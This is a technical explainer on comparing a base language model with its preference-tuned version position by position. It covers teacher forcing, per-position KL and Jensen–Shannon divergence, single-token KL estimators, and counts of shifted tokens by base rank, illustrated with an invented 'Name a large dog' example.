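# Measuring how preference tuning changes a language model at each position of a response

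## What is compared, and how a comparison is set up

A language model assigns a probability to every word or word fragment that could come next in a text. To build an assistant such as ChatGPT, developers first train a network on a very large body of text, which gives a base model. They then train it further to answer questions, follow instructions and write in ways that people prefer. This further training changes the probabilities. To see where, one can run the base model and the tuned model on the same response and compare their predictions at each position.

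*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023), *Shallow Preference Signals* (Qi, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) and *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team at Alibaba, 2026) studied different kinds of further training, and all found the largest change near the start of responses. How to interpret that finding depends on whose text the models read, what preceded each position, how the average handled responses of different lengths, and the sampling temperature.

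### Tokens, prefixes and next-token distributions

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, each of which can be a common word, a piece of a rarer word, or a punctuation mark. A separate program, the tokenizer, splits text into tokens and replaces each with an ID number from a fixed vocabulary.

The position of a token is its place in the response, counting from 1 for the first token after the prompt. The prefix at position $t$ is everything the model has read before that position, which is the prompt $x$ followed by the response tokens $y_1, \dots, y_{t-1}$. After each prefix, the model produces a next-token distribution, written $\pi(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t})$, which gives every token in the vocabulary a probability. These probabilities add up to 1.

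To write a response, the software computes the distribution at position 1, picks a token, appends it to the prefix and repeats for the next position. Greedy decoding picks the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. Either way, each chosen token becomes part of every later prefix, so an early choice can affect everything after it.

The same example, with invented numbers, appears throughout. The prompt is "Name a large dog." Only three tokens have any probability at position 1, to keep the arithmetic simple.

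| Token at position 1 | Base model | Tuned model |
|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.05 | 0.90 |
| "The" | 0.60 | 0.09 |
| "What" | 0.35 | 0.01 |

"The" could open an ordinary sentence about dogs, and "What" could open another question. The tuned model nearly always begins with "Sure".

### How further training makes an assistant

The 0.35 on "What" comes from pretraining, which teaches a model to continue text. On the web, a question is often followed by more questions. Lin and colleagues write that base models given an instruction tend to repeat it, make up further questions, add background, or answer in a form people do not much like.

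Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first remedy. Developers collect large sets of instructions with good answers, written by people or by other models, and train the base model to raise the probability of each answer's tokens. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the technical report for the Allen Institute for AI's open OLMo 2 model family, the SFT mixture for the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models held 939,104 prompts.

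Preference tuning uses judgements about which of two responses is better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict those judgements and then adjust the language model so that its responses score well. A penalty discourages it from drifting too far from a frozen reference model, which is usually the SFT checkpoint where this stage began (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights). Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y^c$ and a rejected response $y^r$, it minimises

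$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^c \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^c \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y^r \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^r \mid x)}\right)$$

where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model, $\sigma$ the logistic function and $\beta$ a constant that sets how tightly the reference model holds. The loss falls as the chosen response becomes more probable, relative to the reference model, than the rejected one.

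The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so standard DPO weights every token's contribution equally, as Zhao, Wang and Wu (2026) point out in *Se-DPO*. Since the formula doesn't favour the opening words, if the tuned model changed most at position 1, the cause has to lie in the data or in how language models learn from it.

A third kind of training, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), rewards correct answers that a program can check, such as the result of a maths problem. This report does not count it as preference tuning because it does not use judgements about which response people prefer. Many open models go through all three kinds of training. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) gives the order in two open pipelines, Tülu 3 and Olmo 3, as SFT, then DPO, then RLVR.

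### The procedure

A comparison takes five steps.

1. Choose two checkpoints, one from before the training of interest and one from after it.
2. Choose a set of prompts.
3. Obtain a scoring text for each prompt, that is, a response along which to evaluate both models.
4. Run both models over the prompt and that same response, and keep each model's next-token distribution at every position.
5. Compare the two distributions at each position.

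Lin and colleagues followed this pattern with 1,000 prompts and described it on their project page, *Alignment as Token Distribution Shifts* (2023). For one pair of models, they recorded the answer that Llama-2-chat, Meta's tuned model, gave to each prompt under greedy decoding. They then gave the untuned Llama-2 the prompt and the first $t-1$ tokens of that answer, and recorded its prediction for token $t$.

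The fourth step works because a model can score words that it would not have written. At each position, the software supplies the next token from the scoring text, regardless of what the model would have picked. This is called teacher forcing, after the training practice of feeding a network the correct previous token in place of its own output. Suppose the scoring text for the dog prompt begins with "Sure", which the base model would open with one time in twenty when sampling. Under teacher forcing, the base model is always given "Sure" and produces a distribution for position 2 based on that opening. *Think Outside the Policy* (2025) describes the same operation as replaying the tuned model's response under the base model.

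Scoring the same text with both models also takes little compute. A transformer, the kind of network behind nearly all current language models, computes its predictions for every position of a known text in one pass, with each prediction depending only on the tokens before it. This makes very large samples practical. *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* (2026) covers 1.84 million response tokens. A small Qwen3 base model and the same model after distillation (training on another model's predictions) both scored each token after an identical prefix.

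The numbers are comparable because both models are evaluated on the same text. If each model wrote its own answer, the twentieth token might fall in the middle of a dog's name in one answer and in a safety warning in the other. A difference between the predictions there would reflect the difference in text as much as the difference between the models. With a shared text, both models have the same prefix at every position, so any difference between their distributions comes from the weights.

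The choice of prompts also matters. Qi and colleagues drew 1,000 instructions from two general instruction datasets, Alpaca and UltraFeedback. The main analysis in *Sparse but Critical* used problems from the AIME mathematics competition, with 32 sampled responses to each. Long derivations and everyday advice begin and end differently, so there is no reason to expect the same positional profile (the curve of average change against position) for both.

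### Which two checkpoints to compare

The most obvious comparison, between the base model and the finished assistant, shows the combined effect of all the further training but not the effect of preference tuning alone. Lin and colleagues compared three such pairs. Llama-2-chat had gone through SFT and RLHF, while the other two tuned models, Vicuna and Mistral-Instruct, had gone through SFT only. Yet in every pair, the base model ranked between 5% and 7% of tokens outside its top three. SFT may account for most of the change and RLHF for little, or RLHF may change things that this count misses. Subtracting one pair's figure from another's would not show which is true, because the pairs used different training data.

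Isolating the effect of preference tuning requires comparing the tuned model with the SFT checkpoint it started from. Qi and colleagues compared a Llama-3 model after iterated DPO with the SFT checkpoint that preceded it, and found that the divergence was high in the early tokens and fell as the response went on. This is more direct evidence about preference tuning than any comparison with a base model, though it comes from one pair of checkpoints. Using the SFT checkpoint as the baseline also matches the training objective, since the penalty in RLHF and the ratios in DPO measure distance from the reference model rather than from the original base model.

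Choosing the right starting checkpoint takes some care because model names can be misleading. Olmo 3 has an "Instruct" line and a "Think" line. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the Instruct SFT stage began from the Think SFT checkpoint, so comparing Instruct-SFT with the base model covers two rounds of SFT. The final Instruct model was trained with DPO and then RLVR, so comparing it with its SFT checkpoint combines the effects of both. The term "base model" can also be misleading. In a separate experiment, Qi and colleagues ran DPO on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and called that starting model the base model, although Meta had already tuned it on preferences.

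For some open model families, every training stage is public, and a few measurements follow one family from base to SFT to DPO. Most of these measure how spread out a model's predictions are, which is related to the distance between two models but not the same. *The Alignment Tax* (2026) reports the mean entropy of next-token distributions for Mistral-7B and its two Zephyr descendants on 200 questions. Entropy is zero when a model puts all its probability on one token and grows as the probability spreads over more of them. The mean was 1.175 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) for the base model, 1.055 after SFT and 0.776 after DPO. The paper attributes the whole 34% fall to DPO, which is the confusion just described. SFT lowered the mean by about 10%, and DPO then lowered what was left by about 26%.

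Another weakness of those averages is that each model's entropy was computed on tokens it generated itself, so part of the fall could come from tuned models writing more predictable text. This problem disappears at position 1, where every model has the same prompt as its only input, apart from differences in formatting. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that the entropy of the same Mistral SFT checkpoint at that position is 37.1% below the base model's. The fall averaged over whole responses was 10%, which suggests that SFT had already narrowed the opening far more than the rest. This is only a hint, because the two papers used different set-ups.

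Neither SFT nor preference tuning seems to narrow predictions more in every case. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026) follows OLMo 2 through SFT and DPO on a story-writing task, using the branching factor. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) defines this as the exponential of the average entropy per token, roughly the number of tokens the model is still choosing among. *Beyond Surface Alignment* concludes from the OLMo 2 results that a stage's effect varies with the training recipe and model size. In a different open pipeline, SFT brought the largest drop. It is therefore unsafe to assume that SFT accounts for little, or nearly all, of the difference in a base-to-final comparison.

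*What a Weight Update Buys* (Shiromani, 2026) comes closer to the comparison wanted here. It measures each stage against the checkpoint before it on the same fixed text, about 51,000 tokens of web pages, chat, mathematics and code. In Olmo 3 at 7 billion parameters, SFT moved the weights by 15% to 16% of their overall size and DPO by less than 0.1%. However, the DPO update changed the predictions 3,300 to 6,200 times as much as a random update of the same size would, while the ratio for the SFT update was five to six.

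In Shiromani's approximation, the effect of a step grows with the square of its length, so the figures for the Instruct line imply that SFT still changed the predictions more in total, by a factor of about thirty. This estimate assumes that random steps of the same length have equal effects at both starting points and that the approximation holds over a move as long as SFT's, but neither assumption is certain. The measurements are also averages over all positions in the text, so they cannot show whether either stage acted mainly at the start of a response.

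### The same tokens for both models

Both checkpoints must use the same tokenizer. If one splits "Newfoundland" into two tokens and the other into three, every later position is misaligned, and the two distributions may not cover the same tokens.

Models in the same family may still split text differently. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* reports that when the Allen Institute first released OLMo 2, the instruct models split text differently from the base models, and the developers retrained the instruct models. Comparing the original pair by feeding each model plain text through its own tokenizer would have measured this mismatch along with the effect of the training.

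The remedy is to tokenize the text once and give both models the same token IDs. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026), which scores documents under many OLMo 2 checkpoints, uses the same IDs, text windows and positions for every model. For its RLVR stages, it uses the tokenizer from the Allen Institute's released DPO model, whose tokenizer files are identical to those of the paper's own SFT models. Special tokens must also match. Shiromani notes that the Llama-3.1 and Mistral tokenizers add a beginning-of-text token by default, while those of Qwen2.5 and Olmo do not. If only one of the two models receives that token, their prefixes differ at position 1.

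## Computing the KL divergence at each position

When both models have scored the same token IDs, every position has two lists of probabilities, one from each model. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence reduces them to a single number. Write $p_t(v)$ for the probability that the tuned model gives to token $v$ at position $t$, $q_t(v)$ for the base model's probability, and $\mathcal{V}$ for the vocabulary. The per-position KL of the tuned model against the base model is

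$$D_t = \mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{V}} p_t(v) \log \frac{p_t(v)}{q_t(v)}$$

The log ratio measures how much more probable a token is under the tuned model than under the base model, and the sum averages it over all tokens, weighted by the tuned model's probabilities. The result, in nats, is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

### The two directions

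Swapping $p_t$ and $q_t$ gives the KL divergence of the base model from the tuned model, which is usually different. For the first token of the answer to "Name a large dog", the two sums are:

| Token | Tuned | Base | $\log(p/q)$ | Term, tuned against base | Term, base against tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.90 | 0.05 | 2.89 | 2.60 | −0.14 |
| "The" | 0.09 | 0.60 | −1.90 | −0.17 | 1.14 |
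| "What" | 0.01 | 0.35 | −3.56 | −0.04 | 1.24 |
| Sum, before rounding | | | | 2.40 | 2.24 |

Nearly all of the 2.40 nats comes from "Sure", which is likely under the tuned model but unlikely under the base model. The 2.24 nats in the other direction come from "The" and "What", which the base model produces and the tuned model now rarely does. The first direction therefore mainly penalises tokens that tuning made more likely, while the second mainly penalises those it made less likely.

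The two totals are close here by coincidence. Suppose further training cut the tuned model's probability of "What" from 0.01 to 0.0001 and gave the difference to "Sure". The KL of tuned against base would rise only from 2.40 to 2.47, because the tuned model already picked "What" very rarely. The KL of base against tuned would rise from 2.24 to 3.85, because the base model picks "What" a third of the time. If the tuned model's probability of "What" fell to zero, the KL of base against tuned would be infinite.

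Papers on training often call these directions "reverse" and "forward". Amos (2026) explains in *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* that the names refer to the order of the arguments when one distribution is fixed and training adjusts the other. With the base model fixed, KL(tuned ‖ base) is the reverse KL. The usual RLHF penalty also uses this direction, so reverse KL is the natural default for studying preference tuning. A study of lost variety has more reason to use the forward KL.

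### Jensen–Shannon divergence

*Sparse but Critical*, the study of RLVR by the Qwen Pilot Team, used neither direction. It measured the Jensen–Shannon (JS) divergence, which compares each distribution with the average of the two, $m_t = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_t + q_t)$:

$$\mathrm{JS}_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p_t \,\|\, m_t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q_t \,\|\, m_t)$$

In the dog example, the average distribution puts 0.475 on "Sure", 0.345 on "The" and 0.18 on "What". The tuned model's KL divergence from this average is 0.43 nats and the base model's is 0.45, so the JS divergence, the mean of the two, is 0.44. The JS divergence is at most $\log 2$, or 0.69. It reaches this maximum when the two models have no token in common, because the average then gives each token half the probability it has under the one model that uses it.

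The team gives three reasons for choosing JS divergence. It is symmetric, so there is no direction to choose. It is bounded, so a few extreme positions cannot dominate an average. It also stays finite when one model gives zero probability to a token that the other model uses. This matters because researchers often lack the memory to keep the whole distribution, and because the team cut unlikely tokens from the distributions it compared.

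However, the ceiling on JS divergence can make a very large change at the first token look much like a moderately large one in a positional profile. Suppose the base model gave "Sure" a probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.05, with the difference going to "The". The opening would be a hundred times less likely under the base model, and the KL of tuned against base would rise from 2.40 to 6.53, but the JS divergence would rise only from 0.44 to 0.53. JS divergence is also symmetric, so it does not show whether the tuned model has gained a habit or lost one.

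### From positions to whole responses

KL has another advantage over JS divergence, which is that its per-position values add up to something meaningful. Let $P(y \mid x)$ and $Q(y \mid x)$ be the probabilities that the tuned and base models give to a whole response $y$. Because log-probabilities add up over the tokens of a response, so do log ratios:

$$\log \frac{P(y \mid x)}{Q(y \mid x)} = \sum_t \log \frac{p_t(y_t)}{q_t(y_t)}$$

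The KL between the two models' distributions over whole responses is the average of the left-hand side when the tuned model writes the responses. To average the term for position $t$ on the right, first hold the prefix fixed and average over the next token. The tuned model draws that token with probabilities $p_t$, so this first average is exactly $D_t$. Then average $D_t$ over all the prefixes that the tuned model might have written. Adding up the positions gives the chain rule:

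$$\mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{y_{<t} \sim P}\left[ D_t(y_{<t}) \right]$$

The end-of-response marker counts as a token here, and positions after it add nothing to the KL divergence. Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) restate this result from earlier work by Malagutti and colleagues in *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*.

To apply the rule to a second position, suppose, again with invented numbers, that the KL at position 2 is 0.10 after "Sure", 0.50 after "The" and 2.00 after "What". The tuned model opens with these words 90%, 9% and 1% of the time, so position 2 contributes 0.155 on average. The KL over the first two tokens is then 2.55 nats, of which the first token accounts for 94%. A positional profile computed this way divides the total KL among the positions, and the RLHF penalty restrains that total.

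The average KL divergences at each position add up to the KL between the two models only if the prefixes come from the first model in the divergence. If the base model had written the prefixes, position 2 would have averaged 1.005 nats, and the sum would not be the KL between the models in either direction. The measurement at each position would still be valid for the prefix it used.

The JS divergences at each position do not generally add up to the JS divergence between the two distributions over whole responses. Over a long response, the per-position values can easily total several nats, while the whole-response divergence cannot exceed 0.69 nats.

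### Estimates from a single token

Computing $D_t$ exactly requires both models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. Many researchers keep much less, often only the probability that each model assigned to the token that appears in the response. *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020), a blog post that much later work relies on, explains that the full sum can take too much computation or memory, and that code is simpler when it stores one log-probability per token.

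Schulman describes three estimators. With $r = q_t(y_t)/p_t(y_t)$, the base model's probability for the token divided by the tuned model's, they are

$$k_1 = -\log r, \qquad k_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(\log r)^2, \qquad k_3 = (r - 1) - \log r$$

The first estimator is the log ratio from the definition of KL, evaluated at one token instead of averaged over all of them. Its expectation is $D_t$, so it is unbiased. But single values vary widely and can be negative, although the KL never is.

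The second estimator, $k_2$, is never negative and usually has lower variance, but it is biased. Schulman explains that the bias can be small when the two distributions are close, because the expectation of $k_2$ and the KL are then the same quadratic function of the difference between the distributions, up to higher-order terms. Those terms begin to matter as the distributions move apart.

The third adds $r - 1$ to $k_1$. This leaves the expectation unchanged, because the base model's probabilities sum to 1 and $r - 1$ therefore has expectation zero. The result is never negative, since $\log r$ is never larger than $r - 1$. Statisticians call the added term a control variate. It reduces the scatter if it tends to be high when the original estimate is low.

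In the dog example, the outcome depends on which token the tuned model happens to draw.

| Token drawn | Probability | $k_1$ | $k_2$ | $k_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.90 | 2.89 | 4.18 | 1.95 |
| "The" | 0.09 | −1.90 | 1.80 | 3.77 |
| "What" | 0.01 | −3.56 | 6.32 | 30.4 |
| Expectation | | 2.40 | 3.98 | 2.40 |
| Standard deviation | | 1.49 | 0.72 | 2.87 |

On average, $k_1$ and $k_3$ give the correct divergence and $k_2$ overstates it by two thirds, but none of the three gives 2.40 on any single draw.

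The last row is surprising given Schulman's own tests, in which $k_3$ did best. Those tests compared two normal distributions with the same spread. With a true KL of 0.005, the standard deviation of $k_1$ was 20 times the true value and that of $k_3$ was 1.42 times. With a true KL of 0.5, the figures were 2 and 1.7, so $k_3$ had lost most of its advantage. In the dog example, $k_1$ has the smaller standard deviation. The cause is the ratio $r$, which is very large for a token with a high probability under the base model and a very low one under the tuned model. The token "What" has a 1% chance of being drawn, and $k_3$ is 30.4 when it is.

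Rare, large values also make an unbiased estimator misleading in small samples, because most estimates are somewhat low and a few are far too high. A hundred draws from the tuned model contain no "What" about 37% of the time, and $k_3$ then averages about 2.11.

An estimator can also add only a fraction of $r - 1$. Amini and colleagues give the weight on $r - 1$ that minimises the variance. In the dog example, this weight is 0.30 and gives a standard deviation of 0.91, lower than that of either $k_1$ or $k_3$. But finding the weight exactly requires the full distributions, and anyone who has those can compute the KL directly. Without them, one has to estimate the weight from a pilot sample.

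These expectations all assume that the tuned model sampled the token from $p_t$. Under greedy decoding, the token at position 1 is always "Sure", so every repeat of the measurement gives $k_1 = 2.89$ and $k_3 = 1.95$, neither of which equals the KL. The exact sum avoids this problem because it uses only the prefix, not the token that came next.

The same caution applies to estimating the KL divergence in the other direction, base against tuned. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) lists simple estimators for this direction, which take their expectations over tokens sampled from the reference model. Schulman also gives an estimator that uses tokens sampled from the tuned model, $r \log r - (r - 1)$. In the dog example, its expectation is correct at 2.24, but the estimate is 90.4 when the sampled token is "What".

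### Advice written for training

Much of the literature on these estimators concerns their use as a training penalty, and its recommendations do not carry over to measurement. Training uses the gradient of the estimate to update the weights, and an estimator can have the right value but the wrong gradient. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) notes that practitioners often prefer $k_3$ to $k_1$ for its lower variance, although $k_3$ gives biased gradients. *KDRL* (2025), which combines distillation with reinforcement learning, points out that $k_2$ has the opposite combination, a biased value with an unbiased gradient. This makes $k_2$ suitable for training, and *A Token-Level Analysis of Sampled-Token Reverse-KL On-Policy Distillation* uses it to train its student model.

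$k_2$ is the worst of the three estimators for a positional profile, because its bias carries into the values the profile shows. The bias was 0.2% of the true value in Schulman's first test, 25% in the second and 66% in the dog example. If the two models differ most at the start of a response, a profile computed with $k_2$ will probably exaggerate the early values more than the later ones and make the decline look steeper than it is.

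### Why the exact sum is steadier

Researchers can't compute the exact KL between whole responses because there are infinitely many possible responses, so they have to sample some. At each position along a sampled response, they can use either the log ratio of the one token that came next or the exact sum over the vocabulary. Amini and colleagues show that the exact sum is an instance of Rao–Blackwellisation, a standard way of improving an estimate by replacing a random quantity with its expected value given part of the sample. Here the random quantity is $k_1$ at position $t$, and its expected value given the prefix is $D_t$.

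The replacement leaves the mean alone, because averaging in two stages gives the same answer as averaging in one. For the variance, the paper's proof uses Jensen's inequality, by which the square of an average cannot exceed the average of the squares. At a single position, the saving takes a simple form:

$$\mathrm{Var}(k_1) = \mathrm{Var}(D_t) + \mathbb{E}\left[\mathrm{Var}(k_1 \mid y_{<t})\right]$$

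The last term is the variance that comes from sampling the token after a given prefix. It cannot be negative, so the variance of $D_t$ is never larger than that of $k_1$. At position 1 of the dog example, the prefix is always the same prompt, so $D_t$ is constant and the whole standard deviation of $k_1$, 1.49, comes from sampling the token.

Amini and colleagues state the same inequality for the total over a response, but there it does not hold in general. Suppose the tuned model's second token is certain, and the base model gives that token a probability of 1 after "Sure", 1/120 after "The" and 1/630 after "What". The log ratios of the two tokens then add up to 2.89 whichever first token the tuned model draws, so the sampled-token total has no variance. The exact sums also average 2.89, but they add up to 2.40, 7.18 or 8.84, depending on the first token. A low log ratio at one position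 can cancel a high one later, and replacing each with its expected value removes this cancellation. The example is contrived, and the problem does not affect a positional profile, which treats each position separately. For whole responses, however, any reduction in variance from using exact sums has to be measured.

The paper's experiment suggests that the saving occurs in at least one case of preference tuning. The starting model was a version of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, that had been further trained on IMDB film reviews. Amini and colleagues applied DPO with 5,000 data points to make its reviews positive. To create the preferences, they sampled four responses per prompt and used a sentiment classifier to pick the more positive response in each of the six possible pairs. To measure the KL, they used the first two to eight tokens of 512 held-out reviews as prompts and generated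 4,000 continuations of each from the tuned model. The table gives the estimated KL over whole responses, in nats, with the standard deviation of the estimates.

| Estimator | 1 response per estimate | 5 responses | 10 responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log ratio ($k_1$) | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Control variate, best weight | 6.76 ± 0.16 | 6.76 ± 0.07 | 6.76 ± 0.05 |
| Control variate, full weight ($k_3$) | 6.28 ± 2.54 | 6.28 ± 1.13 | 6.28 ± 0.79 |
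| Exact sum at each position | 6.76 ± 0.11 | 6.76 ± 0.05 | 6.76 ± 0.03 |

A fall in standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 roughly halves the variance, so the exact sum needs about half as many responses for the same precision, a useful but modest gain. $k_3$ does much worse than $k_1$. Its standard deviation is about 16 times as large, and its mean is too low. Amini and colleagues attribute the low mean to numerical instability in computing the ratio, and the large standard deviation to occasional negative reviews. Like "What", these reviews were likely before tuning and very unlikely after it. The effect was worst for prompts that began neutrally or negatively.

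The experiment applied $k_3$ to whole responses, where the ratio is a product over all the tokens. It should be more reliable when applied to one token at a time, but the example of "What" shows that a single token can still make it unreliable when tuning has changed the model a lot.

Amini and colleagues also ran RLHF five times with each method of estimating the penalty's gradient. Reward and KL varied less between the runs that used the exact sum than between those that used the log ratio.

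### When each method is adequate, and what it costs

Any statement about a particular position in a particular response requires the exact sum. Drawing "Sure" gives $k_1 = 2.89$ regardless of the probabilities the two models assign to "The" and "What", and drawing "The" gives a negative number even though the models differ greatly at that position. Selecting the most changed positions by $k_1$ would therefore partly select unusual draws.

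$k_1$ can be accurate enough for a profile averaged over many responses, provided the tuned model sampled the text from the same distributions being compared. With 1,000 responses and a standard deviation like the 1.49 above, sampling adds a standard error of about 0.05 nats to the average at position 1. That error is small compared with a value of 2.40, but it would hide a difference of 0.02 nats between two later positions if the standard deviation there were similar.

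$k_3$ is the better choice where the two models are close. Bao, Li and colleagues (2026) used it in *Scaling properties of same-family on-policy distillation* to track how far a student model had moved from its starting point. They averaged it over the tokens of each response, which gives a KL per token rather than the total in the chain rule. For the student with 7 billion parameters, the square root of that average was between 0.27 and 0.32 when accuracy peaked, or roughly 0.08 to 0.10 nats per token. An average that small favours $k_3$, but a few positions could still have changed by a very large amount. After preference tuning, such changes seem most likely in the opening tokens, so it is safer to check $k_3$ against the exact sum there before relying on it.

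The exact sum takes almost no extra computing time because both models produce their full distributions anyway. Amini and colleagues show that it does not change how the total computing time grows. The main obstacle is storage. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and four bytes per number, one model's distributions take 0.6 megabytes per position, or 600 megabytes for a response of 1,000 tokens. Storing them for the 1.84 million tokens of the distillation study mentioned earlier would take about 1.1 terabytes per model, while storing only the probability of each token in the text would take about 7 megabytes. *KDRL* calls the memory needed for full distributions prohibitive for training and keeps only the teacher's top few tokens.

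The distributions often don't need to be stored. If both models fit in memory together, the software can run them on the same response, compute $D_t$ at each position, save that number and discard the distributions. It can also process a long response in blocks. If the models don't fit together, the researcher has to save one model's distributions for a batch of responses, load the second model, compute $D_t$ and delete the saved distributions before starting the next batch.

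Zhang and Ba (2026), in *EMA Policy Gradient*, offer a compromise for when even this takes too much memory. They compute the exact terms for the $k$ most probable tokens, draw one more token from the remainder, and weight its log ratio by the remainder's total probability. In the dog example with $k = 1$, the exact term for "Sure" is 2.60, and the draw from the remaining 10% is "The" nine times out of ten and "What" otherwise. The estimate is then either 2.41 or 2.25, and its expectation is still 2.40. Memory use grows with $k$ instead of the size of the vocabulary. The extra token has to come from a separate draw at every position, so the method does not work on a dataset where only the tokens in the responses were kept.

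Rounding can distort even the exact sum where the two models almost agree. *Sparse but Critical* found such near-agreement at more than 83% of positions after one kind of RLVR and more than 98% after another. For example, if the tuned model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the base model gives them 0.501 and 0.499, the two terms of the KL are about −0.000999 and 0.001001. These nearly cancel, leaving a sum of about 0.000002, so a rounding error of 0.1% in either term would be half as large as the sum. Amos demonstrates this cancellation in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic and warns that the 16-bit format BF16 makes it worse.

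The fix is to do the subtraction and the sum in higher precision, or to add $q_t(v) - p_t(v)$ to each term, which leaves the total unchanged and makes every term non-negative. This is the correction that turns $k_1$ into $k_3$, applied to the whole vocabulary. It still needs accurate log ratios, and it cannot restore differences lost to rounding in the models' outputs. The errors are too small to create or hide a peak of 2 nats at the start of a response, but they can distort a plot on a logarithmic scale or a count of positions that appear unchanged.

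## Ranking tokens under the base model and counting shifted tokens

Computing an exact KL divergence requires both models' full distributions, and a value such as 2.40 nats is hard to interpret. A simpler method is to check whether the two models have the same most probable token and, if they don't, where the tuned model's token ranks under the base model. Lin and colleagues based much of their analysis on this check, and several later studies adopted it.

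### Base rank and the three classes

The scoring text is the tuned model's greedy response, so each token $y_t$ is that model's first choice. At each position, the software sorts the vocabulary by the base model's probabilities, and the place of $y_t$ in this list is its base rank:

$$\eta_t = 1 + \left|\{v \in \mathcal{V} : q_t(v) > q_t(y_t)\}\right|$$

The base rank of $y_t$ is one plus the number of tokens to which the base model gives a higher probability than $y_t$. Lin and colleagues call a position unshifted if the base rank is 1, marginal if it is 2 or 3, and shifted if it is above 3.

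In the dog example, greedy decoding starts the response with "Sure". The base model gives "The" a probability of 0.60, "What" 0.35 and "Sure" 0.05, so "Sure" has a base rank of 3 and the position is marginal.

The method needs to store only one whole number per position. It doesn't need the tuned model's probabilities, so it works when only that model's greedy responses are available.

The original study used 1,000 prompts from existing collections, including 800 general requests and 200 meant to draw out harmful answers. For Llama-2-7b and its chat version, 77.7% of tokens were unshifted and 92.2% had a base rank of 3 or better. That leaves 7.8% shifted, slightly more than the 5% to 7% the same paper reports for its three pairs of models. Different averaging could explain the gap. If each response counts equally, a short refusal with several shifted tokens affects the average as much as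 a long answer with few.

The choice of threshold makes a larger difference. Lin and colleagues set it at 3 because the base model might still sample its second or third choice. Under greedy decoding, however, any rank other than 1 means the base model would have written a different token. By that standard, 22.3% of the tokens changed. In a response of 250 tokens, a threshold of 1 gives about 56 changed tokens and a threshold of 3 gives about 20, so a study should report both counts.

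The shifted tokens in the three pairs were mostly words that set the tone or structure of an answer. Some open a response, such as "Hello", "Thank" and the "Of" in "Of course". "Here" and "including" often introduce a list, and "Rem", the first piece of "Remember", starts a closing reminder. Others, including "However", "cannot", "sorry" and "apolog", are used in refusals and warnings. Some of these probably come from the harmful prompts, which made up a fifth of the set.

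Words that carried the facts of an answer were mostly unshifted. In one example, the base model ranked the answer, "Chihuahua", first at its position in the response, and also ranked details of the breed's weight and length first at theirs.

### Where rank and KL disagree

Base rank records the order of the probabilities but not their size. The invented cases below, each with a different base distribution, show how much base rank can differ from the KL divergence of the tuned model against the base model.

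| Change from base to tuned model | Base rank | Class | KL in nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" rises from 0.05 to 0.90 in the dog example | 3 | Marginal | 2.40 |
| The top token rises from 0.40 to 0.99 | 1 | Unshifted | 0.86 |
| One token falls from 0.999 to 0.01 and another rises from 0.001 to 0.99 | 2 | Marginal | 6.78 |
| Tokens at 0.501 and 0.499 swap places | 2 | Marginal | 0.000008 |
| In a list of 0.26, 0.253, 0.247 and 0.24, the top and bottom tokens swap places | 4 | Shifted | 0.0016 |

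The figure of 0.86 nats assumes that all the other tokens lose probability in the same proportion. The model now chooses that token almost always, up from less than half the time, but the position counts as unshifted because the base model already ranked the token first. If preference tuning mainly raised the probability of phrases that were already likely under the base model, a count of shifted tokens would miss nearly all of the change.

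The last two rows have the opposite problem. The distributions are almost identical, but the base model gave its top tokens nearly equal probabilities, so a tiny change reordered them. One of these positions counts as shifted, while the change of 6.78 nats counts only as marginal.

Lin and colleagues describe marginal tokens as still likely to be sampled by the base model and shifted tokens as rather unlikely to be. This is often true, but the definitions don't guarantee it. A token in fourth place can have a base probability of up to 0.25, since at least three other tokens must be at least as probable. The table shows that a token in second place can have a base probability of almost zero.

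A simple remedy is to record each token's base probability as well as its rank. Lin and colleagues used this probability as a third measure. For "Sure", a base probability of 0.05 shows that the opening was unusual, which the label "marginal" doesn't convey. Base probability still doesn't detect growing certainty, because it remains 0.40 even if tuning raises a top token's probability from 0.40 to 0.99. Detecting that change requires the tuned model's distribution, or a KL computed from it.

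### Average ranks and sampled tokens

Some studies report the mean base rank instead of a count. Ranks range from 1 to the size of the vocabulary, which can exceed 100,000, so a few extreme values can dominate the mean. For example, if the base model ranks 99 of 100 tokens first and the other 5,000th, the mean is about 51.

The order of very improbable tokens also means little. A move from rank 5,000 to rank 10,000 may only halve a negligible probability, but it doubles that token's contribution to the mean. The median avoids this problem, although it is 1 whenever more than half the tokens are unshifted. The geometric mean is more informative. It is found by averaging the logarithms of the ranks and exponentiating the result, which gives 1.09 in this example.

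A low mean rank can also be misleading. If half the tokens had rank 1 and half had rank 8, the mean would be 4.5, but half the tokens would be outside the top five. Lin and colleagues conclude that the tuned model's token is usually among the base model's top five because the average base rank soon falls below 5. The finding that 92.2% of tokens are in the top three supports this conclusion much better.

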